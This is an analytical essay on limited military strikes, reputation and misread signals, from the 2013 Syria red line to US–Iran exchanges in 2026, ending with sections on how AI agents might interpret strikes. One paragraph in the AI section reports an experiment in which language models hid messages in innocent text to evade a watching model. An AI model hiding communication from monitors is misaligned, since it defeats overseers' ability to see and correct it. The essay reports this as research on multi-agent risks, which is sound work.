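The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled two states that would both prefer peace but do not know this about each other. He concluded that spirals into conflict between such states probably make up a small proportion of the conflicts we observe, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, reply that this need not be true when the states interact repeatedly.

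How much time two states spend in conflict because of misread signals depends partly on how long each conflict lasts. Suppose two peaceful states exchange signals every month, and each month there is a 1 per cent chance that one misreads the other and starts a conflict lasting 50 months. On average they will have 100 months of peace and then 50 of conflict, so they will spend a third of their time in conflict even though misreadings are rare. If the conflict never ended, reducing the monthly risk would only postpone it.

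In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, conflict can become permanent when a state does not know when its opponent has misperceived its action. The state sees only a hostile response, which it may take as proof that the opponent was hostile all along. If both states can see the same garbled signal, they eventually return to cooperation. The sender of a limited strike therefore has a reason to find out what the receiver thinks happened before interpreting the reply. The model is much simpler than reality, where governments sometimes change their leaders or open their files, and a conflict that would be permanent in the model may then end.

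### The dispute over past behaviour

Many leaders strike because they fear that doing nothing, or too little, will invite challenges elsewhere. Snyder and Diesing found "massive evidence" that statesmen expect others to judge their resolve by what they did in earlier crises, but "little evidence" that statesmen judge their opponents this way.

Two later books strengthened these doubts. Jonathan Mercer used the crises over Morocco and Bosnia before the First World War to test his theory that adversaries seldom acquire a reputation for weakness. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how German leaders assessed Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British leaders assessed Soviet threats in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders considered whether an opponent had the power to carry out a threat and enough at stake to want to,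 and paid little attention to whether it had carried out earlier threats. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials continued to take his threats seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

If Press is right, a light strike should do little harm to the sender's reputation, because the next adversary will look at the sender's fleet and what it has at stake. But Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, give three reasons why historians might find no effect of reputation even if one exists. One is that officials may not write down what everyone in the room already knows. Another is that officials may use the past to judge an opponent's interests. If a minister says that the sender "does not really care about those waters", a historian may record this as a judgement about interests, even though the minister based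 it on seeing the sender back down there last year.

The third reason is selection. Countries with weak reputations are challenged more often, and by different kinds of challenger. The invented figures below compare two countries that face the same 40 potential challengers. Ten are determined and will challenge either country. The other 30 are opportunists, who will challenge only a country they think will give way. Each country threatens war whenever someone challenges it.

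| | Firm reputation | Weak reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Determined challengers | 10, of whom 2 retreat | 10, of whom 1 retreats |
| Opportunists | None | 30, of whom 7 retreat |
| Threats that succeed | 2 of 10 (20 per cent) | 8 of 40 (20 per cent) |

The firm country's reputation spared it 30 crises, and determined challengers were twice as likely to retreat from it as from the weak country. A historian who studied only the crises would miss this and might conclude that reputation was worthless, because both countries' threats succeeded equally often. The opportunists who might have been easy cases for the firm country never appear in its record.

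Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo therefore looked at which countries get challenged in the first place, a comparison that the crisis studies leave out. In a 2015 statistical study of many disputes, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged later. But a country may back down this year and face another challenge in three years because its neighbour is still strong and greedy. Statistical controls for military power help with this problem, but greed is hard to measure.

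### Whose reputation it is

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who backed down. Renshon and colleagues define the effect of reputation as a difference between two probabilities:

θ = P(stands firm now, given that it stood firm before) − P(stands firm now, given that it backed down before)

They measured θ in two survey experiments, one about countries A and B and the other about a detailed scenario of conflict between the United States and Iran. To separate a country's reputation from its leader's, they varied whether the same leader had been in charge in the earlier crisis. They attributed any effect that remained under a new leader to the country's reputation, and any additional effect under the same leader to the leader's. Both effects appeared in both experiments, and the leader's was about half as large as the country's.

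On those proportions, two-thirds of a reputation would survive a change of leader. Saddam Hussein therefore had reason to expect George W. Bush to behave somewhat like Bill Clinton, although he expected too much similarity. Renshon and colleagues also found that the leader's share was larger when the leader had more influence over foreign policy. Their respondents were not heads of government, so the proportions may differ for the people whose judgements matter most.

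Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) likewise argues that leaders acquire reputations of their own, and that their early actions in office matter a great deal. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) describes increasing agreement among scholars that reputations exist and belong to both states and leaders. Part of Press's argument may still hold, because an adversary may use a state's record to decide whether to start a dispute, then look mainly at power and interests once it has begun.

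Goldfien and colleagues also explain why a minor fight may teach observers little. A weak leader who expects many future disputes has a reason to fight over something small, because looking tough now may prevent trouble later. Observers know this and discount the show of strength. When the stakes are high, leaders are more likely to do what they really prefer, so their choices reveal more. Even high-stakes choices in domestic politics can be revealing. In 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and an aide to the speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed.

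By this reasoning, the radar strike should not greatly change the sender's reputation, since little is at stake. Most studies of reputation also compare states that stood firm with states that backed down, and a limited strike fits neither group. A researcher who counts the radar strike as standing firm assumes that the receiver saw it that way.

### Whether limited strikes look weak

In a 2020 roundtable on the ethics of limited strikes, Lupton drew on her work on reputation to argue that such strikes rarely achieve their goals and tend to show that the leaders who order them have weak resolve. Costly-signal theory supports her argument, since a limited air strike risks few of the sender's own people and commits its leaders to nothing further. Abigail Post's statistical study of air power as a signal, *Flying to Fail*, points in the same direction. She argues that air power requires comparatively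 little sacrifice from the sender and finds that it is less effective at coercion than uses of force that require more.

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer replied from French practice. He thinks limited strikes can help a little to compel a target to change course, if the sender is willing to escalate when the first strike fails. The first strike then works as a sample of what will follow. His condition is sensible, but it makes the argument hard to test afterwards, because anyone can blame a failed strike on the sender's unwillingness to escalate. A fair test would need evidence from before the strike that the sender was willing to escalate, such as aircraft and munitions already in place for a second round. Those preparations would also make the sender's promise of restraint harder to believe.

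Lupton and Vilmer are partly making different comparisons. In the radar example, an irresolute sender launched a light strike with probability 0.8 and a heavier one with probability 0.05, leaving a 0.15 probability of no reply. For each of the other two types, the probability of no reply is 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the contemptuous receiver would put the probability that the sender is irresolute at 0.69 after either no reply or a light strike, but at 0.18 after a heavier strike. A light strike therefore looks weaker than a heavy one, but no weaker than doing nothing. Different assumptions would change the numbers, but anyone claiming that limited strikes damage a reputation needs to specify what the leader would have done instead.

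### What a failed strike shows

Micah Zenko's *Between Threats and War* (2010) examines 36 limited American military operations after the Cold War. Just over half achieved their military objectives, such as destroying a target, but fewer than 6 per cent achieved all their political ones, such as changing a government's behaviour.

Zenko's count cannot establish that the targets saw weakness, because an operation could fall short of its political aims for other reasons. The target may have understood the message but cared more about the dispute than the sender did, as Ellsberg thought Hanoi had. It may have feared a larger attack and decided that giving way would only encourage one. It may have been unable to do what the sender wanted. The sender may also have had several political aims, and an operation that achieved two of three would not count as having achieved them all.

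Governments also tend to choose limited strikes for problems that they have failed to solve by other means and do not consider worth a war. Anything they tried against such problems would probably have a low success rate. Renshon and colleagues note that demands backed by threats of force seldom succeed either, so limited strikes are not unusual in often failing.

To show that a strike failed because it looked weak, a researcher would need records of how resolved the target thought the sender was before and after it. If the target thought the sender less resolved afterward and then became bolder, Lupton's explanation would have good support. If the target thought the sender more resolved and still refused to comply, the strike failed for another reason. Post's and Zenko's data record outcomes, so they can show that limited force often fails to get the sender what it wanted, but not what the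 target believed.

### The Syrian red line

Many American politicians treat Syria in 2013 as proof that restraint destroys credibility. President Barack Obama had said in 2012 that using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". In August 2013 Bashar al-Assad's government killed more than a thousand people with sarin, a nerve gas. On 31 August, according to *Syria, Threats of Force, and Constitutional War Powers* (2013), Obama announced that the United States should respond with limited strikes. He also asked Congress to approve them, but it never did. *Credibility and War Powers* (2014) quotes him as saying a few days after the announcement, "The international community's credibility is on the line." Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Obama did not strike.

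Zakaria writes in *Trump's red lines mean nothing now* that it became "an article of faith" that this decision had been one of Obama's central errors. Marco Rubio, then a senator, spoke of "generational and reputational damage". Chuck Hagel, Obama's defence secretary at the time, later said the decision had hurt American credibility. *The Credibility Myth*, a scholar's blog post, rejects that view as misguided.

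Shapiro (2026), in *America's Samurai Myth*, reaches the opposite conclusion from the critics. He argues that Obama's 2013 decision led to an agreement that destroyed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, whereas Donald Trump's later strikes on Syria achieved nothing. Shapiro compares the critics' view to the belief that a samurai who draws his sword must shed blood or lose his honour. He notes that advocates of force cited the 2013 episode again in January 2026 to urge Trump to enforce a red line against Iran.

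Assad's concession does not fit easily with the claim that limited force looks weak. John Kerry, the secretary of state, had publicly promised that any strike would be "unbelievably small". Yet Assad agreed to give up weapons whose existence he had not previously admitted. He or his Russian allies may have feared that a small strike would grow, in which case Vilmer's explanation fits better than Lupton's. But the agreement also spared Assad a strike and could not be carried out without him, so he may have thought it a good bargain.

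The later strikes are also hard to interpret. Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield in April 2017 after another sarin attack. Chemical attacks continued, and a year later, after one on the town of Douma, the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France. Chemical attacks then became rare, which might be the small effect that Vilmer describes, but by then Assad had recaptured most of the areas where he had been using the weapons.

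Critics also blame the 2013 decision for Russia's seizure of Crimea the following spring. Russia cared far more about Crimea than the United States did and had troops based there, so Press's theory would explain the seizure without Syria. A record of Putin telling his advisers that Obama's retreat had changed his mind about Crimea would be good evidence for the critics. The order of events is very weak evidence, since Russia had also sent troops into Georgia in 2008, five years before the Syria decision.

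## How recent limited strikes were read at the time

Most government files on the strikes of the past few years are still closed, but officials and analysts now argue publicly, within hours of a strike, about what it meant. Several times between 2020 and 2025, for example, Iran fired missiles at an American base or at Israel and indicated that it had finished, and its opponents argued about whether it had held back or missed.

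### Al-Asad, January 2020

In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, who ran the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad. Five days later, Iran fired 16 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American troops. Eleven hit Al-Asad, one of the bases, and killed nobody. The Iran Primer, a reference site, reproduces both sides' statements from that night. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, wrote that Iran had "concluded proportionate measures in self-defense" and did not seek war. Minutes later President Trump wrote "All is well!", but added that officials were still assessing the casualties and damage.

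Many American officials thought Iran had deliberately spared the troops, and VOA's *Top US General* describes this as the administration's general view. Task & Purpose's *Milley* reports that some American and European officials told Reuters the Iranians had purposely avoided barracks. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, disagreed. He thought, based on where the missiles had landed, that Iran was trying to destroy equipment and kill people, though he stressed that this was only his own assessment.

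The missile analyst Ian Williams first thought that Iran was avoiding deaths, but he withdrew that view a month later in CSIS's *Uncomfortable Lessons*. The missiles had hit sleeping quarters at about half past one in the morning. They came in waves, with pauses long enough that people might leave their shelters before the next one. Iran did warn the Iraqi government about 90 minutes ahead, but it may have done so for the sake of its relations with Baghdad, and it could not be sure that Iraq would pass the warning on.

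General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said in CBS News' *Who would live and who would die* that he moved about half of the 2,000 troops and nearly all the aircraft off the base, but only after he was sure that the Iranians had downloaded their last commercial satellite photographs of the day. If this worked, Iran's planners thought they were firing at a full base. McKenzie estimated that the attack would otherwise have killed or wounded 100 to 150 Americans, though he had reason to present his own decision as a success. An Iranian commander quoted by Crisis Group said the strikes "were not meant to cause fatalities", but he had just as much reason to present a disappointing result as intended.

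On this evidence, Iran was probably willing to kill Americans but did not insist on it. An order given before the attack would be better evidence of Iran's intent than what either general said afterwards. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Retaliation*, Michael Eisenstadt mentions such an order for an earlier strike. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly approved an attack on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019 on condition that no civilians or Americans died.

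Trump responded to the attack on Al-Asad with sanctions and an offer to talk. Iran had not counted on this, and its air defences, on high alert that night, shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake. McKenzie was certain that the United States would have retaliated if Americans had died, so peace depended at least as much on satellite photographs and luck as on how Washington interpreted Iran's intentions.

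### Iran's strikes on Israel in 2024

On 1 April 2024, an air strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus killed seven Revolutionary Guard officers. Israel did not acknowledge the strike. On the night of 13 April, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Iran told the UN Security Council that it considered the matter concluded.

Freedman (2024), in *Why Iran's attack on Israel failed*, compares Iran's attack with the Tonkin raid that Schelling admired. Iran was responding to a breach of the rules, said it had aimed mainly at the base used for the Damascus attack, and presented its response as a single act. But many of its weapons malfunctioned, and Israel and its partners shot down most of the rest. Five ballistic missiles reached the Nevatim airbase but did not close it, and the only reported casualty was a seven-year-old girl, who was badly injured.

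Freedman thinks that Iran meant to hurt Israel, asking why it would otherwise have wasted so many weapons on a gesture. Because the attack did so little harm, he thinks it conveyed weakness more than strength. Eisenstadt also doubts that the attack was symbolic. He argues that a few dozen missiles and drones would have been enough for a symbolic attack, whereas Iran needed a large salvo to get anything through Israel's defences. McKenzie, by then retired, called the attack "as close to a maximum effort as they could generate", according to The Daily Wire's *Ex-CENTCOM Chief*. That estimate looked doubtful by October, when Iran fired many more ballistic missiles at Israel.

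*Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation* (Tallis, 2025) classes Iran's April attack on Israel as "performative aggression", in which the attacker relies on the target's defences to limit the damage. Iran sent slow drones first, which gave Israel hours of warning. But Iran could not know how well the defences would work. About 4 per cent of the ballistic missiles reached the airbase. If 20 per cent had reached their targets, 24 large warheads would have landed. If Iran had wanted to be sure of doing little damage, it could have chosen a safer way to do so.

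President Joe Biden advised Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "take the win". Israel still responded, but it attacked only a single airbase near Isfahan and caused negligible damage. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that a casual observer would take such a small response for weakness. Israel's leaders held back, it explains, because they wanted to finish the war in Gaza before opening another front. Benny Gantz, a member of the war cabinet, had said that Israel would punish Iran, but would choose when and how. Anyone in Tehran who concluded from the strike that Israel was afraid to fight would have been badly mistaken.

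On 1 October, after Israel had killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah and an Iranian general, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the attack "defeated and ineffective". *Misinterpret Iran's signals of restraint at your peril*, an article in The Hill by a Stanford researcher who studies revenge in crises, calls this interpretation dangerous. It argues that Iran limited the damage in both April and October to avoid a regional war, and that Israeli and American officials wrongly concluded that it could not have done more.

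The small amount of damage cannot show whether Iran held back, because good air defences would also have limited it. Iran's choices before launch are better evidence. In April it warned of the attack well in advance. In October it used ballistic missiles without sending slow drones ahead of them, and Tallis, who counts two deaths and tens of millions of dollars in damage, treats that attack as a real contest of resolve. The Stanford warning is therefore more convincing about April than about October.

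Israel answered the October attack by destroying radars that guided Iran's long-range air defences. The head of the Revolutionary Guards had announced in April that Iran would retaliate for "any attack", but Iran did not retaliate for this one. According to Eisenstadt, it increased its production of highly enriched uranium instead.

### The answer at Al Udeid

Israel went to war with Iran in June 2025, and on 21 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Two days later, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American airbase in Qatar. Eisenstadt regards this response as clearly calibrated. He writes that Iran fired fourteen missiles because the Americans had dropped fourteen bombs. A matching number is easy to recognize, which fits Schelling's view that proposals should be simple. Iran also told Qatar and the United States in advance, and the base's usual aircraft had left weeks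 before.

Trump called Iran's strike "a very weak response". He thanked Iran for the early notice, which he said had kept anyone from being hurt, and announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran the same day. Iran had fired a similar number of missiles in its earlier strike on Al-Asad, also under Trump, but this time the direct warning and the empty base left much less doubt about whether it wanted to kill Americans. Even so, Tallis reports that analysts and politicians were far from unanimous that Iran had designed the strike to fail.

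### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said belonged to terrorist groups. Its defence ministry called the action "focused, measured and non-escalatory in nature" and said India had hit no Pakistani military facilities. Pakistan called the strikes an act of war. It said they had hit mosques and killed civilians, and it authorised its armed forces to respond.

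India described the strikes by the kind of target, and Pakistan by where they landed and who died. Some of the sites were in Punjab, Pakistan's political heartland, well outside disputed Kashmir, and India had not struck there since the war of 1971. Pakistan also could not treat the strikes as a reprisal without accepting that it had provoked them. In public, at least, it called them an unprovoked attack on its cities.

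India's director general of military operations later said that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who had answered that a severe response was inevitable. This suggests that Pakistan's generals may have understood the limits India had set and decided to fight anyway. Within three days the two countries were attacking each other's airbases. They agreed to stop on 10 May.

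### American strikes on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei, and a ceasefire followed in April. On 8 June Iran reportedly shot down an American helicopter. The United States responded by attacking radar and air-defence sites, according to War on the Rocks' *Strike, Counterstrike, Repeat* (2026). Few real strikes have so closely resembled the imaginary radar strike, but in this case Iran had good reason to be fearful, because the United States had been waging a full-scale war on it two months earlier.

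Raufoglu reported in *Limited Strikes, Larger Signal* that senior American officials and regional experts saw the strikes as a limited warning rather than the start of a broader campaign. Iran responded by attacking American bases, and the United States then hit Iran much harder. Brangham and Taraporevala reported in *Trump calls off threatened strikes, says deal with Iran is close* that Iran's foreign ministry called the American strikes "acts of aggression" that had made the ceasefire meaningless. Trump cancelled a third night of bombing on 11 June, citing progress in the negotiations, and the two governments reached an interim agreement within days.

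The American officials may have been sincere about the first strikes. But they were also prepared to do more if Iran replied, so the warning led to larger strikes a day later. An Iranian planner who expected heavier attacks would have been right, even if he misread what Washington wanted.

The next exchange began in late June over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, when the United States accused Iran of attacking a cargo ship and struck missile stores and coastal radars. The American command for the region called the strikes a response to "unwarranted aggression against commercial shipping" (Al-Monitor, *US and Iran trade strikes putting new strain on Mideast ceasefire*, 2026). Iranian state television spoke of renewed American aggression and reported Iranian attacks on eight American installations (Press TV, *Decisive response*, 2026). Although each side had publicly blamed the other, they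 agreed on 28 June to "stand down for now", in the words of an official quoted by DW (2026), and their negotiators met in Doha two days later (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes a pattern in which Iran hit merchant ships, the United States replied with limited strikes, and Iran attacked Gulf states allied with Washington. That pattern ended in July. Washington revoked a licence for Iranian oil sales, which War on the Rocks' *Fraying Deals and Rising Strikes* (2026) describes as one of the agreement's main financial incentives. The United States then struck on two consecutive nights. On the second night it hit 90 targets over a wider area, including two bridges, according to Iran, and Iran extended its own attacks to Jordan. A single night of strikes on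 coastal military sites had become a limit that both sides could recognise, and the new strikes went well past it.

The United States later bombed Iran for thirteen nights in a row and then stopped. Iran said it would hold its fire for as long as the Americans did, according to CFR's *Latest News*. The White House did not clearly explain why it had stopped. An official involved in the mediation calls the pause a "positive signal" in NPR's *U.S. pauses attacks on Iran for a second straight day*. An Iranian attack on American forces ended the pause after only a few days.

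In November, after a longer lull, another small strike set off a similar argument. American aircraft hit a missile launch site on Qeshm Island, and a military official called the strike self-defence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US strikes Iranian IRGC missile launch site on Qeshm Island*. But the newspaper also thought the arrival of a third aircraft carrier meant the Americans were probably preparing for escalation, if not outright war. The United States had 53,000 troops in the region. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reports that Bahrain and Kuwait then said they had intercepted Iranian weapons, while Trump told an Israeli interviewer that he was "not rushing" to decide anything and might wait until the new year. Tehran therefore had to interpret a small strike, a very large force and a president who seemed to be in no hurry. The expense of sending carriers suggests serious intent,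 but a government might send them either to fight a war or to frighten Iran into a deal.

In early December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense". PBS News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reported that on 4 December an American aircraft mistakenly shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian drone and missile threats. Until somebody traced the error, observers could easily have taken the crash for an Iranian success.

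### Calling a strike weak to avoid answering it

A leader who does not want to retaliate has good reason to call a strike weak, whatever he thinks of it. Trump declared that all was well at Al-Asad before anyone had finished counting the casualties. He later described the injuries as "not very serious", while the Pentagon's count of brain injuries rose from 34 to 109. His most senior general, Mark Milley, thought Iran had been trying to kill those troops. Trump may have disagreed, but he would have had reason to say the same things even if he privately agreed.

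According to Eisenstadt, Iranian officials similarly played down the damage from the American bombing in June 2025 to reduce pressure for a stronger reply. When Iran was the attacker, it tended to exaggerate. Iranian television claimed 80 Americans had died at Al-Asad, and after the attack on Israel in April 2024 Iranian media circulated footage of a burning site that was actually a Chilean vineyard. The two sides' conflicting accounts may have made it easier to stop, since each public could believe that its own country had come out ahead.

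A government that publicly dismisses an attack may still retaliate. Sullivan called the October attack ineffective and promised severe consequences on the same day. Leaders who want to strike back can also emphasize what the attacker intended rather than what it achieved. Freedman saw that Israel could respond in April 2024 either to the attempt to hit it with hundreds of weapons or to the slight damage they had done.

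The attacker may misunderstand the dismissal, too. Suppose American officials recognise that Iran has held back and call its strike feeble so that they can end the exchange. Iranian officials who take this literally will think that they lost respect by holding back, and they may decide to hit harder next time.

A historian would need a government's private assessments from the days before it decided how to respond to know what it believed. The precautions it took would also be evidence. A government that called a strike pathetic and then rushed air defences to the base was probably more worried than it admitted.

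### Whether Iranian restraint invited war

According to a popular claim, Iran brought on the wars of 2025 and 2026 by retaliating so mildly that Israel and the United States learned they could attack it without much harm to themselves. This claim goes beyond the general dispute over reputation because it concerns what a few people in two governments thought before two particular decisions.

To support the claim that Iran's restraint invited the war, one would need Israeli and American estimates of how Iran would respond to a major attack, made before and after each Iranian strike. The estimates would have to fall after the strikes because officials thought Iran was unwilling to do more. If officials concluded from the interceptions that Iran was *unable* to do more, then its failure, rather than its restraint, invited the war. One would also need some evidence that the lower estimates changed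 the decision to attack.

Other explanations could produce the same decision, and an outside observer could not tell them apart. Suppose a government values the results of an attack at 30, puts the harm from full retaliation at 100, and thinks the chance of full retaliation is 40 per cent. The expected harm is 40, so it does not attack. If earlier Iranian restraint lowers that chance to 20 per cent, the expected harm falls to 20 and it attacks. Even at 40 per cent, it would attack if damage to Iran's forces and allies reduced the harm from full retaliation to 60, for an expected harm of 24, or if fear of an Iranian bomb raised the value of attacking to 50.

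There is good evidence that the military balance and the nuclear dispute both changed. CFR's *Conflict With Iran* reports that Israel's attacks in October 2024 and the fall of the Assad government in Syria had greatly weakened Iran and its allies. Israel attacked in June 2025, one day after the UN's nuclear agency declared Iran in violation of its obligations and while the United States was holding talks with Iran that Israel opposed. Netanyahu later said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. That date fits all three explanations, because it came soon after Iran's October strike and Israel's reply, when Iran was also producing more highly enriched uranium.

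The stated cause of the 2026 war was Iran's refusal to end all enrichment. The war also followed massive protests in Iran and the largest American build-up in the region since 2003. The strike on Al Udeid eight months earlier may have encouraged American planners, but it does not explain why the United States attacked in February.

The claim has some support. In November 2025, before the second war, Tallis warned that repeated performative strikes might convince a defender that the attacker could do no better, and so encourage those who wanted a stronger response. Eisenstadt had suggested in June that the Trump administration's willingness to bomb Iran showed it understood how much Iran wanted to avoid a major war. If so, Washington took advantage of Iran's restraint rather than misreading it.

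In 2026, Iran attacked American facilities in five countries, hit airports and energy plants in the Gulf, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. If American officials expected a response as limited as Iran's earlier attack on Al Udeid, they made the same mistake as Saddam Hussein, who assumed that an opponent would stay as restrained as before.

Harsher strikes also might not have protected Iran. If McKenzie was right about Al-Asad, killing many Americans there would have brought retaliation in 2020. Heavier strikes might have deterred the later wars or started one sooner.

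## Reasons AI agents might share or avoid these errors

Governments could use AI systems to help interpret a strike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. In the radar case, the sender might rely on such an agent to choose the target, and the receiver might rely on another to work out what the strike meant.

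AI agents seem able to avoid some of these human errors. In 1969, Chinese leaders took a quiet National Day as proof of a coming attack. An agent that had recorded its probabilities in advance and applied Bayes' rule could not have done so. An investigator could also use that record to check whether the agent had counted its prior twice.

Consistency alone would not keep AI agents from making these errors. The calm, contemptuous and fearful receivers of the radar strike were all consistent, but they reached three different conclusions. To do better, the agents would have to correct each other's starting points.

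### Whether honest agents can go on disagreeing

A theorem in game theory seems to imply that AI agents could avoid these errors. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that people with the same prior cannot disagree about an event's probability once their estimates are common knowledge (each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on).

In Aumann's illustration, two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. The other sees tails and puts it at one-third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimates to one-half.

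Two agents can know each other's estimates yet disagree. Suppose four situations are equally likely, and a third country is planning an attack only in situations 1 and 4. Agent A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Agent B can tell only whether it is situation 4. In situation 1, A puts the chance of an attack at one-half and B puts it at one-third. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they still disagree because B cannot rule out situation 3, where A would not know B's estimate.

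They can settle the disagreement by talking. B announces its estimate of one-third, which lets both rule out situation 4. A then repeats its estimate of one-half. In situation 3, A would now have said zero, so B can rule that out too and raises its estimate to one-half.

The proof uses averages over all the situations that the two agents' common knowledge leaves possible. If A's estimate would be one-half whichever piece of private information it held, its average over those situations is also one-half. B's estimate must equal its average for the same reason. Because the agents share a prior, the two averages are the same, so their estimates must be equal.

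Two agents could exchange estimates to settle facts that neither controls, such as whether a gunboat or a drifting mine damaged the patrol ship. This helps much less with the sender's intentions, because the sender's agent may already know whether an attack is coming, and the receiver's agent would have to trust what it says. Aumann notes that exchanging estimates makes them common knowledge only if the two people "trust each other", and a receiver with that much trust could believe the sender without using his theorem.

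Agents from different developers may also lack a common prior. Their developers will have trained them on different text and corrected different faults, and rival armed forces would probably add their own secret histories of past crises. If all of this training counts as information, as Fey and Ramsay would argue, the agents still share a prior and could in principle agree by exchanging everything they had learned. But neither government would hand over its secret files, and an agent might not be able to tell which documents led to a particular estimate. Each agent might also suspect the other of systematic error, which Aumann offered as one reason why people who respect each other still disagree.

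*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that honest agents can get close to agreement without a common prior, but they may need to exchange many messages. With a common prior, they need at most on the order of 1 ÷ (*δε*²) messages, regardless of the number of possible situations, *D*. Here *ε* is the gap they will tolerate and *δ* is the chance of missing that target. Without a common prior, Nayebi's limit is on the order of *D* + 1 ÷ (*ε*²*δ*²).

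If the agents accept a gap of 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, 1,000 messages are enough with a common prior, ignoring constant factors. Without a common prior, the limit is more than a billion messages if 30 yes-or-no facts describe the crisis, because *D* is then more than a billion. Both figures are upper limits, and the agents might finish sooner in an easy case. But Nayebi assumes that the agents want to agree, and finds that noisy messages between agents with limited computing power make the process far slower.

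Rational agents can also learn from each other's willingness to fight. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that two rational states cannot go to war merely because each expects to do well. If both are ready to fight, each should infer that its own estimate was too favourable. An AI agent that always lowered its estimate in this way would avoid a mistake that generals often make. However, the argument assumes that either side can keep the peace by declining to fight, and a state cannot do that if its opponent prefers war.

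### Agents with the same training

Two rival governments might buy their agents from the same developer. The agents would then have more similar priors, and each could predict the other by working out what it would do in the other's position.

Shared background seems to help language models understand one another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4, released in 2023, got its messages through undetected 26 per cent of the time. Success rates rose significantly when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the watching model lacked. A limited strike also depends on shared background, since Schelling's rivers and coastlines work as limits only if both sides recognise them. However, the communicating models in the experiment were trying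 to help each other, which adversaries may not be.

Predicting a rival by analogy will fail if the two governments have given their copies different instructions or secret information. Copies can also make the same mistakes, and Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of networks of similar AI systems. Suppose each of two agents has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a naval exercise for an invasion. Both will make the mistake 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they are copies with the same fault looking at the same photographs.

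A shared blind spot could even help two agents understand each other. If both treat the loss of an unmanned radar station as trivial, the receiver's agent will interpret the strike as the sender's agent predicted. But the receiver's ministers may consider the loss serious, in which case both agents will be wrong about what happens next.

### What behaviour leaves open

An agent that does not trust its rival's statements has to rely on the rival's conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little conduct alone can establish about goals. They were writing about machines that learn what humans want by observing them. In their model, a reward function *R* represents what a person wants, and a planner *p*, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those wants into actions. The observer sees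 only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

For any behaviour and any goal, some planner, or method of choosing actions, would produce that behaviour from that goal. Suppose the sender's agent destroys one radar station and stops. Three different explanations fit this behaviour perfectly. The agent may want a limited exchange and be good at getting one, it may want a huge war and reliably choose the action least likely to start it, or it may have no goal and destroy radar stations regardless.

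Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. An explanation that reverses both the goal and the planner is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler. An observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply, such as the assumption that people are usually competent at things they do every day. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. It is less clear that the same assumptions suit an AI agent, which may be very good at one task and very bad at another that a person would find similar.

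When a state's AI agent uses only limited force, some ordinary explanations of its restraint would worry an intelligence service. The agent may have struck lightly because little was at stake, in which case it might fight much harder over a port than over fishing grounds. Its developer may have trained it to be reluctant to kill, so that it would also hold back over the port, and a rival that discovered this could take the port. Or the agent may have made a mistake, such as overestimating the damage one missile would do, which its programmers will correct before the next crisis.

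Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. A receiver who knew that much would not need to know the sender's goals, because it could already predict whether the sender would attack. Real receivers have seen the sender act in only a few situations, and they want to infer its goals so they can predict what it would do in others.

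Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* shows how such predictions can fail no matter how much past behaviour the observer has seen. A model is unidentifiable if another model predicts exactly the same observations. Clifton's example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who always rejects offers below 20 per cent of the pot may dislike unfair treatment, or he may want a reputation for refusing bad offers because he expects to play again.

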